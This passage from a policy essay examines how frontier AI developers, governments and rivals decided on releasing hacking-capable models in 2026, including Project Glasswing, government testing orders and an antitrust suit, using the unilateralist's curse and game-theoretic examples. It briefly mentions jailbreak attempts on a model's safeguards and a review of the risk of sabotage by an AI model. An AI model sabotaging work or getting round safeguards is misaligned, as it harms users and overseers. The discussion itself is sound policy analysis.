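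Some outsiders agreed with the decision. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, expected similar capabilities to spread soon and thought the software industry needed time to prepare. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating but, like the supporters, assumed that the choice was Anthropic's to make.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company first worked for several weeks with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic consulted more widely than any developer had over GPT-2, although it apparently still made the final decision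 itself.

By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said the slow part was now checking them, reporting them to the right people and getting them fixed. A model can produce reports much faster than the volunteers who maintain open-source software can read them, so a programme meant to give defenders a head start can also overwhelm those volunteers.

Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. The programme's roughly 200 members were at most one in a thousand of them. This share understates the programme's benefits, because many members maintain software that others use. Anthropic thought that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a small company with its own software still had to wait for someone else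 to decide whether it got access, and had no obvious way to contest the decision.

Anthropic also departed from ordinary coordinated disclosure by publicly describing what Mythos Preview could do on the day it announced the restriction. This gave defenders outside the programme a reason to hurry. Competitors and attackers also learned that such a model was achievable, a fact that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep private while defenders prepared.

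### What rivals did

OpenAI began its own restricted programme within about a week, and by July both companies had made models of this generation generally available.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to selected defenders |
| Mid-April | OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, with a more permissive version for vetted defenders |
| 5 May | The US government announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
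| By mid-May | Security teams are using GPT-5.5, and outside testers have compared GPT-5.5-Cyber with Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing, and President Trump signs an order on testing before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use |
| 12 June | A government directive leads Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
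| 1 July | Fable 5 is available again worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally |

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, mainly restricted the version of its model with fewer safeguards, whereas Anthropic had withheld its whole model from everyone outside its programme. Claw Times, relaying a report by Axios, described two versions of GPT-5.4-Cyber, one with standard safeguards for broad use and a more permissive one for vetted defenders. OpenAI demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cybersecurity staff on 21 April. It kept restricting access this way for GPT-5.6, planning to reserve the riskiest hacking, biological and chemical abilities for vetted organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

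The two programmes partly converge, since both companies accepted that defenders should get certain abilities first. But each company drew up its own list and decided for itself how much to offer everyone else, so an attacker can turn to whichever company has the less restrictive policy.

Anthropic's own restraint lasted only nine weeks, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5. A week before that release, it wrote that general access to Mythos-level abilities would need very robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. Anthropic later said that it, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. The company may have changed its mind as the results came in, or it may have settled for safeguards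 that were less than ideal, but in either case it decided for itself when they were good enough.

There is less evidence about open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Finding a flaw in a large program is harder than recognising a known one, and building a working attack is harder still. Still, the claim suggests that Anthropic was not withholding all of the skill from the public, because models with some of it were already available to download.

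### How long one company's restraint could matter

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If progress elsewhere followed the trend, a typical leading model would reach the same level around November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. In June, Anthropic similarly forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

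A model's lead over the trend can differ from its lead over the nearest competitor. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months, so the gap between the two models was roughly four months of ordinary progress. The intervals overlap, so the gap could be much smaller.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside testing suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Epoch AI, comparisons with GPT-5.5 had looked so close because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and because several older tests were too easy to distinguish the two models. Newer tests showed a clear difference. This explanation is convincing for GPT-5.5, but it does not fully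 settle how the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber compares with Mythos.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also called the model a step up over earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks that take many steps. Epoch AI notes that the model completed one such simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model tested had failed all ten. The journalist Tom Quinn reported the institute's main reservation at the time, which was that it could not tell from these tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

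Mythos Preview's advantage was clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked data-transfer software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools.

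Restricting the model therefore probably did little to stop attackers from finding weaknesses, which they could already do with other tools. It did more to delay them in turning known weaknesses into working attacks. A delay of a few months is useful if defenders can repair their most important software in that time, but it is much too short to replace old equipment in hospitals or water systems. The delay would have been even shorter if OpenAI had released its most permissive version to everyone.

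### Whether the government can delay a release

On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that officials can see the full extent of a model's abilities. The agreements support information sharing and voluntary improvements, but the announcement mentions no power to delay a release.

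The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set out a broader process, in which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking skills above a classified threshold. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can choose those partners together with officials. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

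It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to check software flaws and coordinate repairs. Joining is voluntary. The clearinghouse is close to the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues had recommended, but it handles software flaws rather than reports of new AI abilities.

The government's role was formally only advisory, but ten days later it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already public. The directive of 12 June used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

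Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government's letter gave no details that could be used to check its account. The models stayed offline for over two weeks. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that the controls had been relaxed.

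The US government acted before GPT-5.6 was released. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Two White House offices made the request, and officials approved customers case by case. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Lutnick had also phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without approval. OpenAI complied, but said in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from defenders.

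Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI tested the model, with OpenAI's technical staff in Washington to answer questions. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI therefore accepted a result it disliked, which no laboratory had done under the Partnership on AI's guidance or the Forum's agreement. This is hard to call deference, because a minister had reportedly issued a warning and a competitor had just lost access to its own product for two weeks.

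Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reported that only potential participants would see the details. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the framework covers only closed models. Officials told companies they would not test open-weight models for the time being. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that a company could not realistically refuse once the White House considered its model a security risk. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

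A single reviewer with a veto can greatly reduce the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that a government office is as accurate as one developer, makes independent errors, and can block any of the five developers in the worked example. The chance of a harmful release falls from 58% to about 9%, because the office and at least one developer must both misjudge it. However, a good release is now prevented about 16% of the time, whereas without the office it almost always went ahead. If the office cannot block one of the developers, the chance of the harmful release rises to about 23%.

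The framework's exemption for open weights leaves that kind of gap. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and later on again, but nobody can do that with published weights, so a review before release would be most useful for the open-weight models that the framework exempts. Foreign developers are also harder to reach.

The arrangements are still changing. On 3 December, the leaders of the administration's AI task force and of AI companies set deadlines for four goals of their accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

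### The PHP leak of October 2026

Even well-established coordinated disclosure can fail when one person speaks early. In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, became public before their fixes were released. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the dates for the more widely discussed flaw.

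| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | The PHP team opens a private advisory for the finders' report |
| 25 September | Developers propose a repair |
| 18 October | They complete its final version |
| 20 October | Word leaks, and the team gives advance notice of a release |
| 21 October | The team publishes the repair |
| 22 October | The date on which everyone had agreed to publish |

The leak began with an anonymous post on the discussion site Hacker News. Someone took it down, but screenshots had already reached social media, and an image of a tool for exploiting the flaws was also circulating. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real and published their reference numbers, remarking that "we were all supposed to wait" until Thursday. Each further disclosure must have seemed less harmful than the one before, since the secret was already partly out.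 Gokaslan and Cohen had reasoned similarly when they published their copy of GPT-2.

The PHP team brought its release forward a day in response, but website owners had to act on rumours in the meantime. Daubois found that the leak was accurate about how serious the problem was but wrong about most of the details people needed. The most repeated advice was to change a setting that helped with only one of the two flaws. None of the outside accounts he read included the official advisory's first recommendation for the other flaw. An agreed schedule gives defenders correct instructions and a fix at the same time, but the leak left them without either.

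Not all the attacks resulted from the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the public leak, so someone had either heard about them privately or found them independently. Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that a few maintainers had known about the underlying bug for two years. Keeping it secret had evidently not got it fixed, and people who find flaws set disclosure deadlines to prevent this.

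The embargo also mostly served its purpose. It held for 54 of the planned 56 days, long enough for the team to finish a fix that changed 390 files. If the same post had appeared in early September, website owners would have learned of a critical flaw before a fix was available.

Project Glasswing depends on many embargoes of this kind holding at once. Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and each stays dangerous until someone fixes it. If 1% of them leaked early, there would be more than 100 leaks. Most would matter far less than the PHP flaws, but they would fall to maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle.

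An agreement to delay the release of open-weight models would be more fragile. When word of the PHP flaw leaked, the PHP team could limit the damage by publishing its repair early. If several developers agreed to hold back their weights for six months while defenders prepared, and one published after two months, the others would have no finished repair to release early. Defenders would have to do the remaining four months of work while attackers already had the model.

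## Why cooperation stopped short of joint decisions

People who find and fix a software flaw can keep an embargo because they agree that the flaw is dangerous and have settled when they can discuss it. AI developers have not managed this for a model. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings, yet each still decides alone what to release, so a lack of contacts can no longer be the reason. The number of research groups explains why academics could not hold a common line on GPT-2, but it does not explain the lack of joint decisions among the few companies that train the most capable models.

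On 29 September 2026, many of their leaders met at the White House to mark the accord that six companies signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The people who could have agreed to make decisions jointly were present, but the accord left each company to supervise itself.

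### Misjudgment and racing

Under the unilateralist's curse, harmful releases come from misjudgment, but in a race an agent gains by moving first and may release even when it judges the danger correctly.

Suppose two companies have equally risky models. If both wait for better safeguards, each gains 3. If one releases while the other waits, the first gains 4 and the second gets nothing. If both release, each gains 1. Whatever its rival does, a company gains 1 more by releasing than by waiting, so both release and end up with 1 instead of 3. Neither has misjudged the risk, and more evidence would not help, because both already know that waiting together is better. A fine of more than 1 for releasing early would help, because waiting would then be the better choice whatever the rival does.

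Under the unilateralist's curse, well-meaning agents can avoid most harmful releases by pooling their estimates, without the threat of penalties. Fines would make everyone more reluctant to release, which would also prevent some good releases.

OpenGPT-2 is the closest of the GPT-2 cases to a pure example of the unilateralist's curse, because Gokaslan and Cohen had no product to sell and thought that publishing would help defenders. Two conversations were enough to change Connor Leahy's decision, which suggests that talking can persuade someone in that position. The motives behind academic preprints are more mixed, because a researcher may sincerely think a paper is harmless and also want to publish before a competitor does.

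The hacking models of 2026 are harder to classify. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave defenders early access, so they apparently saw much the same danger. By July, both had made models of that generation generally available. Each company may have trusted its safeguards, feared losing customers to the other, or both.

The best evidence of a race is the call for a slowdown in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI more acute. Berkowitz reported that the leaders of the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace. But their proposals depended on rivals slowing down too, which suggests that the main obstacle was competition rather than disagreement about the danger.

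Amodei's plan separates what a company can do alone from what it cannot. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second step, limiting the rate of progress, would require coordination among companies in democratic countries and, for some of it, government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive promised within a day to match the commitment on evaluators. Giving evaluators access does not carry a delay's risk of losing customers to a competitor.

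Public endorsements commit leaders to little, however, and the four may have disagreed privately about how serious the danger was. Racing can also make the curse worse. A company that stands to earn a great deal from a release has a motive to believe it is safe, so its errors probably lean towards optimism, unlike those in the basic model.

In a race, a joint decision procedure therefore also needs a way for participants to check on one another. Well-meaning agents who have agreed to a vote need only respect the result, but even if racing companies all voted for a common delay, each would have a reason to break it. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

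### The cost of leaving someone out

Even a perfectly enforced agreement controls only the developers who join it. In the five-agent example, each agent would wrongly release a harmful model 16% of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose that four of them accept a vote that needs three in favour. They wrongly approve the release only 1.4% of the time, but the fifth still decides alone. Nothing happens only if the vote fails and the outsider also holds back, so the chance of a harmful release is

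1 − (0.986 × 0.841) ≈ 17%

If only three agents join and decide by majority, they wrongly approve the release 6.8% of the time. Both outsiders hold back 71% of the time, so the overall chance that the release goes ahead is 34%.

| Agents bound by the vote | Votes needed | Agents outside | Chance of harmful release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 3% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 34% |
| 0 | None | 5 | 58% |

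Nearly all of the 17% comes from the single outsider. If the four members promised never to release the model, the figure would fall only to 16%. They would gain far more by persuading the fifth developer to join than by making their own rule stricter.

Membership would matter less if developers made similar mistakes. But those who stay outside are probably not a random selection, because a developer who thinks the danger is exaggerated has less reason to join. If the lone outsider overestimates the value of release by half a standard deviation on average, it releases the harmful model 31% of the time by itself, and the overall chance of release rises from 17% to 32%.

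In a race, an outsider also gives each member a growing reason to leave the agreement, because members give up sales while the outsider takes their customers. This makes it hard to start with a small pact and add members later.

Amodei's second step leaves out developers in China, whom he would approach through governments in the third step. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If the controls kept Chinese companies from building comparable models, fewer outsiders could make the same release. But the controls would do nothing about a capability those companies already had, and could make them less willing to join.

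### What competition law allows

An agreement strong enough to stop a race to release could violate competition law, which exists largely to keep rivals from agreeing to compete less. Rivals who agree to delay a product are agreeing to compete less, whatever their motive.

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A shared standard for testing models would probably be judged under the rule of reason. An agreement between rivals only to delay their launches would be riskier, because it looks like an agreement to limit supply.

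Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than it might seem. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association ban competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering could be dangerous. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. The expert also feared that if safety could justify such an agreement, companies would soon use many other social goals as excuses.

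European Union law bans agreements that restrict competition, and lists limits on technical development as an example. An agreement can still be lawful if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. But companies mostly have to judge this themselves and risk being wrong. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The EU's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. A waiver from the US government would therefore not settle the same companies' legal position in Europe.

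American companies soon faced this problem in court. On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes the July statement by AI company employees and the leaders' public replies to Amodei, such as Elon Musk's, which read in full "Dario is right". They may struggle to prove that these amounted to a deal.

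The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. They call joint decisions a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint. The argument from the unilateralist's curse supports the opposite conclusion, since it treats separate decisions as the source of the problem. The plaintiffs also raise an old concern about conformity, that a few powerful companies should not settle matters of public safety in private. They do not oppose companies asking public bodies for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

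Sharing safety facts carries much less antitrust risk than making joint decisions about release. If one company tells another about a jailbreak, both can fix it and go on competing. To decide jointly on a release, companies would have to share information such as when each plans to launch and how long it is willing to wait. Rivals could use the same information to coordinate their business. The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept its agreement narrow, and antitrust law helps explain why its members exchange warnings but do not make release decisions together.

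#### Guidance or an exemption

Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety discussions between companies "or at least enable" them. The first response came on 15 September, when Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and the administration called the bid "moat-digging".

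Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption too, though many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the leading developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber is a business lobby and its experts were a selected group, so their answers do not measure legal opinion generally.

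A review letter would give companies limited reassurance because it states only the department's intentions and does not stop customers from suing, as the four subscribers did. Congress could protect companies from such suits by passing an exemption, but that would be much harder to obtain and could outlast the danger that justified it.

The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. This seems right for common tests and security standards, but more doubtful for the step that would matter most here, a company agreeing to delay a model because the others had voted against it.

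By November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. His outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the pace of development. A law can bind rival companies without an agreement between them, including companies that would have refused to sign one, but only within a country's borders.

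Competition law cannot explain the whole pattern. It did not keep two students at Brown University from consulting OpenAI's policy team, or make the Partnership on AI leave a binding vote off its list of options. The law makes agreements between competitors risky, but a developer that hears of a rival's warning and independently postpones its own model has made no agreement. There is little sign of companies deferring to a rival's doubts in this way, although it is lawful.

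### Clauses that follow the least cautious developer

Some companies have written their rivals' behaviour into their own safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards its most capable models need. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI does not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model rated "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. A group of the company's leaders recommends what counts as sufficient.

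The same revision added an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

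Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar exception in a footnote. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself, because it would then be adding little to the overall risk. In that case it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

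There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, strict limits on a hosted one may mainly inconvenience honest users and even drive them to the less safe product. A company that could never relax its promises in response to rivals might also refuse to make strong ones. OpenAI's conditions are better than silently weakening its rules, and other developers would at least learn from the public acknowledgement that something had changed.

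But the clause is the opposite of epistemic deference. A developer may become less cautious when it learns that a rival has gone ahead, and that rival is likely to be the developer that most underestimates the danger.

The effect could be large if many companies had the same rule. In the five-agent example, an average of 0.8 developers wrongly release the harmful model when each acts on its own estimate. If any such release led all the others to follow, the average would rise to 2.9. OpenAI's conditions should prevent some of this, but the third gets easier to meet with every release, because each new model adds less to a danger that is already public.

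None of OpenAI's four conditions requires anyone outside the company to agree. A stronger clause could require OpenAI to ask the rival what evidence it had and to consult other developers before lowering a safeguard. It could also require OpenAI to adopt stricter rules when a competitor credibly reported a danger, until OpenAI's own tests had ruled the problem out.

Amodei hopes that imitation can instead raise companies' safety standards. He asks new recruits at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators fits this account. Yet he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and rejects a halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. By that reasoning too,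 the least cautious developer limits how far the others can slow down.

### Caution or commercial secrecy

AI companies keep much more of their work private than they did in 2019. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was most reluctant to publish innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini model look bad by comparison. People concerned about misuse have long recommended similar delays, but the reported reasons for this embargo were mostly commercial, and Google DeepMind set the rule for itself.

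Anthropic's reasons are harder to separate. In autumn 2026 it gave METR extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its research, but it could redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

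Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous, and Amodei had argued two months earlier that it was. But a company would also want to hide such information from its competitors for commercial reasons.

The secrecy affected what the public could learn about risk. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the same report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review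 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Describing that uncertainty more candidly in public would hardly have given competitors a technique to copy.

How much outsiders can learn from a company's silence depends on why it withholds findings. Suppose that a finding is as likely to be dangerous as harmless, and that a company withholds 95% of its dangerous findings. If it also withholds 10% of its harmless findings for commercial reasons, a withheld finding is dangerous about 90% of the time. If it withholds 70% of them, the figure is only about 58%. Commercial secrecy therefore makes it much harder for outsiders to defer to the company's judgment, even when some of its silence reflects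 real concern.

Holding back a finished model is better evidence of concern than holding back a research method, because the company gives up possible sales. Even costly restraint can mislead when the company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it down. Amodei presented coordination as a way for developers to gain time without giving up their commercial advantage.

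An independent reader can provide a better check. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR (2026) had done similar work in the spring, when it received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on what Anthropic left out of the public version. But such a review does not always cover the company's reasons for withholding material. In a separate review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR did not examine whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave out the non-public evidence on which the report relied.

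A future reviewer could report how much of the withheld material could have helped criminals do harm and how much was mainly useful to competitors. The reviewer could also ask whether Anthropic had privately warned other developers of any danger they might share. If Anthropic had found a hazard in using AI to speed up research, the companies it most wanted to keep from catching up would also have most needed the warning.

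## Whether deferring to the group would have done better

Most developers kept the right to decide alone what to release, but this did damage only if a group would have decided better. Many people in machine learning doubt that a group would have. They expect groups to prevent more good work than harm, and they can point to years of open releases without a catastrophe.

### Defiant individuals in history

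Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judging by past cases, it is not at all clear that following the principle of conformity would have made the world better. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often while their contemporaries disapproved and institutions tried to stop them.

Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, revealing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with clearance to read the documents presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

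Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful defiance better than failed defiance. They also suggest extending the imagined vote to people who could not have acted, since many of them might have supported the leak. The second reply is a little convenient, because the public could not judge the documents without reading them, and a leaker who gets to choose the voters can usually find some who agree.

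Their best reply is that the curse can be real even if people acting alone have done more good than harm overall. Scholars in the past often deferred so much to authority that the curse may have brought the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. Scientists now win prizes for originality and for being first, so deference may no longer offset the curse. In 2019 the pressure in machine learning was mostly to publish, so the dissidents of earlier centuries are a poor guide to the GPT-2 case. Their example may be more relevant to a researcher whose company withholds a paper for commercial reasons.

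The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressures against acting alone are permanent: the wish to fit in, loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost funding and promotions, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. A general rule of conformity would add to these pressures. Anyone who wants to stop a project should therefore argue from its specific dangers.

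Some of the essay's heroes are weak examples. Harriet Tubman helped enslaved people escape, and Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis, but the people they defied did not share their aims, so the curse does not apply. A commenter makes a similar objection about Ellsberg, many of whose colleagues had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers revealed. Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, fits better because they also wanted their patients to live, and deferring to them would have cost lives. But a hospital could try handwashing, count the deaths and stop if it did no good, while a developer cannot test open weights this way because a release can't be undone.

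The essay makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, on the grounds that people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. A model that is good at hacking doesn't easily fit this exception, because the same skill helps people both repair and attack software.

How much harm comes from letting each agent decide alone depends on how often the most optimistic one is wrong. Compared with that arrangement, a majority vote in the five-agent example prevents about 55 of every 100 proposed harmful releases and blocks about 3 of every 100 good ones. If good and harmful releases matter equally, letting each agent decide is better only when fewer than about one in 19 proposed releases is harmful. If a harmful release did ten times as much damage as a good one does good, and was no easier to recognise, the threshold would fall to about one in 180.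 For ordinary papers, the share of harmful ones may well be low enough to favour letting each agent decide.

### The case for open research

Advocates of open models point out that withholding a model can be unilateral too. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that the developer of a closed model alone decides how it behaves for all its users. People who download open weights can change the model's behaviour to suit their needs.

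Much research on how models work and how to make them safer requires the weights. Some researchers also need a model without safety filters, for example to simulate toxic language online. A company that hosts its models can retire them, and then nobody can repeat an experiment that relied on one. Few researchers could train their own replacement. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices.

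Wide access also brings in people whom developers overlook, including members of the groups that a faulty system harms most, and they have often found problems that developers missed. And if many products depend on one model, a single flaw can affect them all. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that organisations can run an open model without sending their data to its developer. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research.

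The Chinese company Z.ai applied this argument to hacking when it launched its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, so that a few closed-model companies would not control them. Z.ai was promoting a product, but its argument is a fair criticism of Project Glasswing, which reached only a small fraction of those who needed such tools.

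A vote among leading companies could make the problem worse, because they would be voting on their competitors' products. In the worked example, the good release has a benefit of 1. If each of five voters undervalued a rival's release by that amount, they would block the good release half the time, compared with 3% for unbiased voters.

Open weights do not, however, give researchers everything they want. Kapoor and colleagues note that tracing a model's biases to their source requires the training data, which developers of open models often keep private. Controlled access can also be enough for many studies that need a model but not the right to redistribute it. The research case for open weights is strongest for people to whom no company would think to give access.

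### What a release adds to existing dangers

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the harm people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst following their method takes six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
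3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could strengthen their defences in response.
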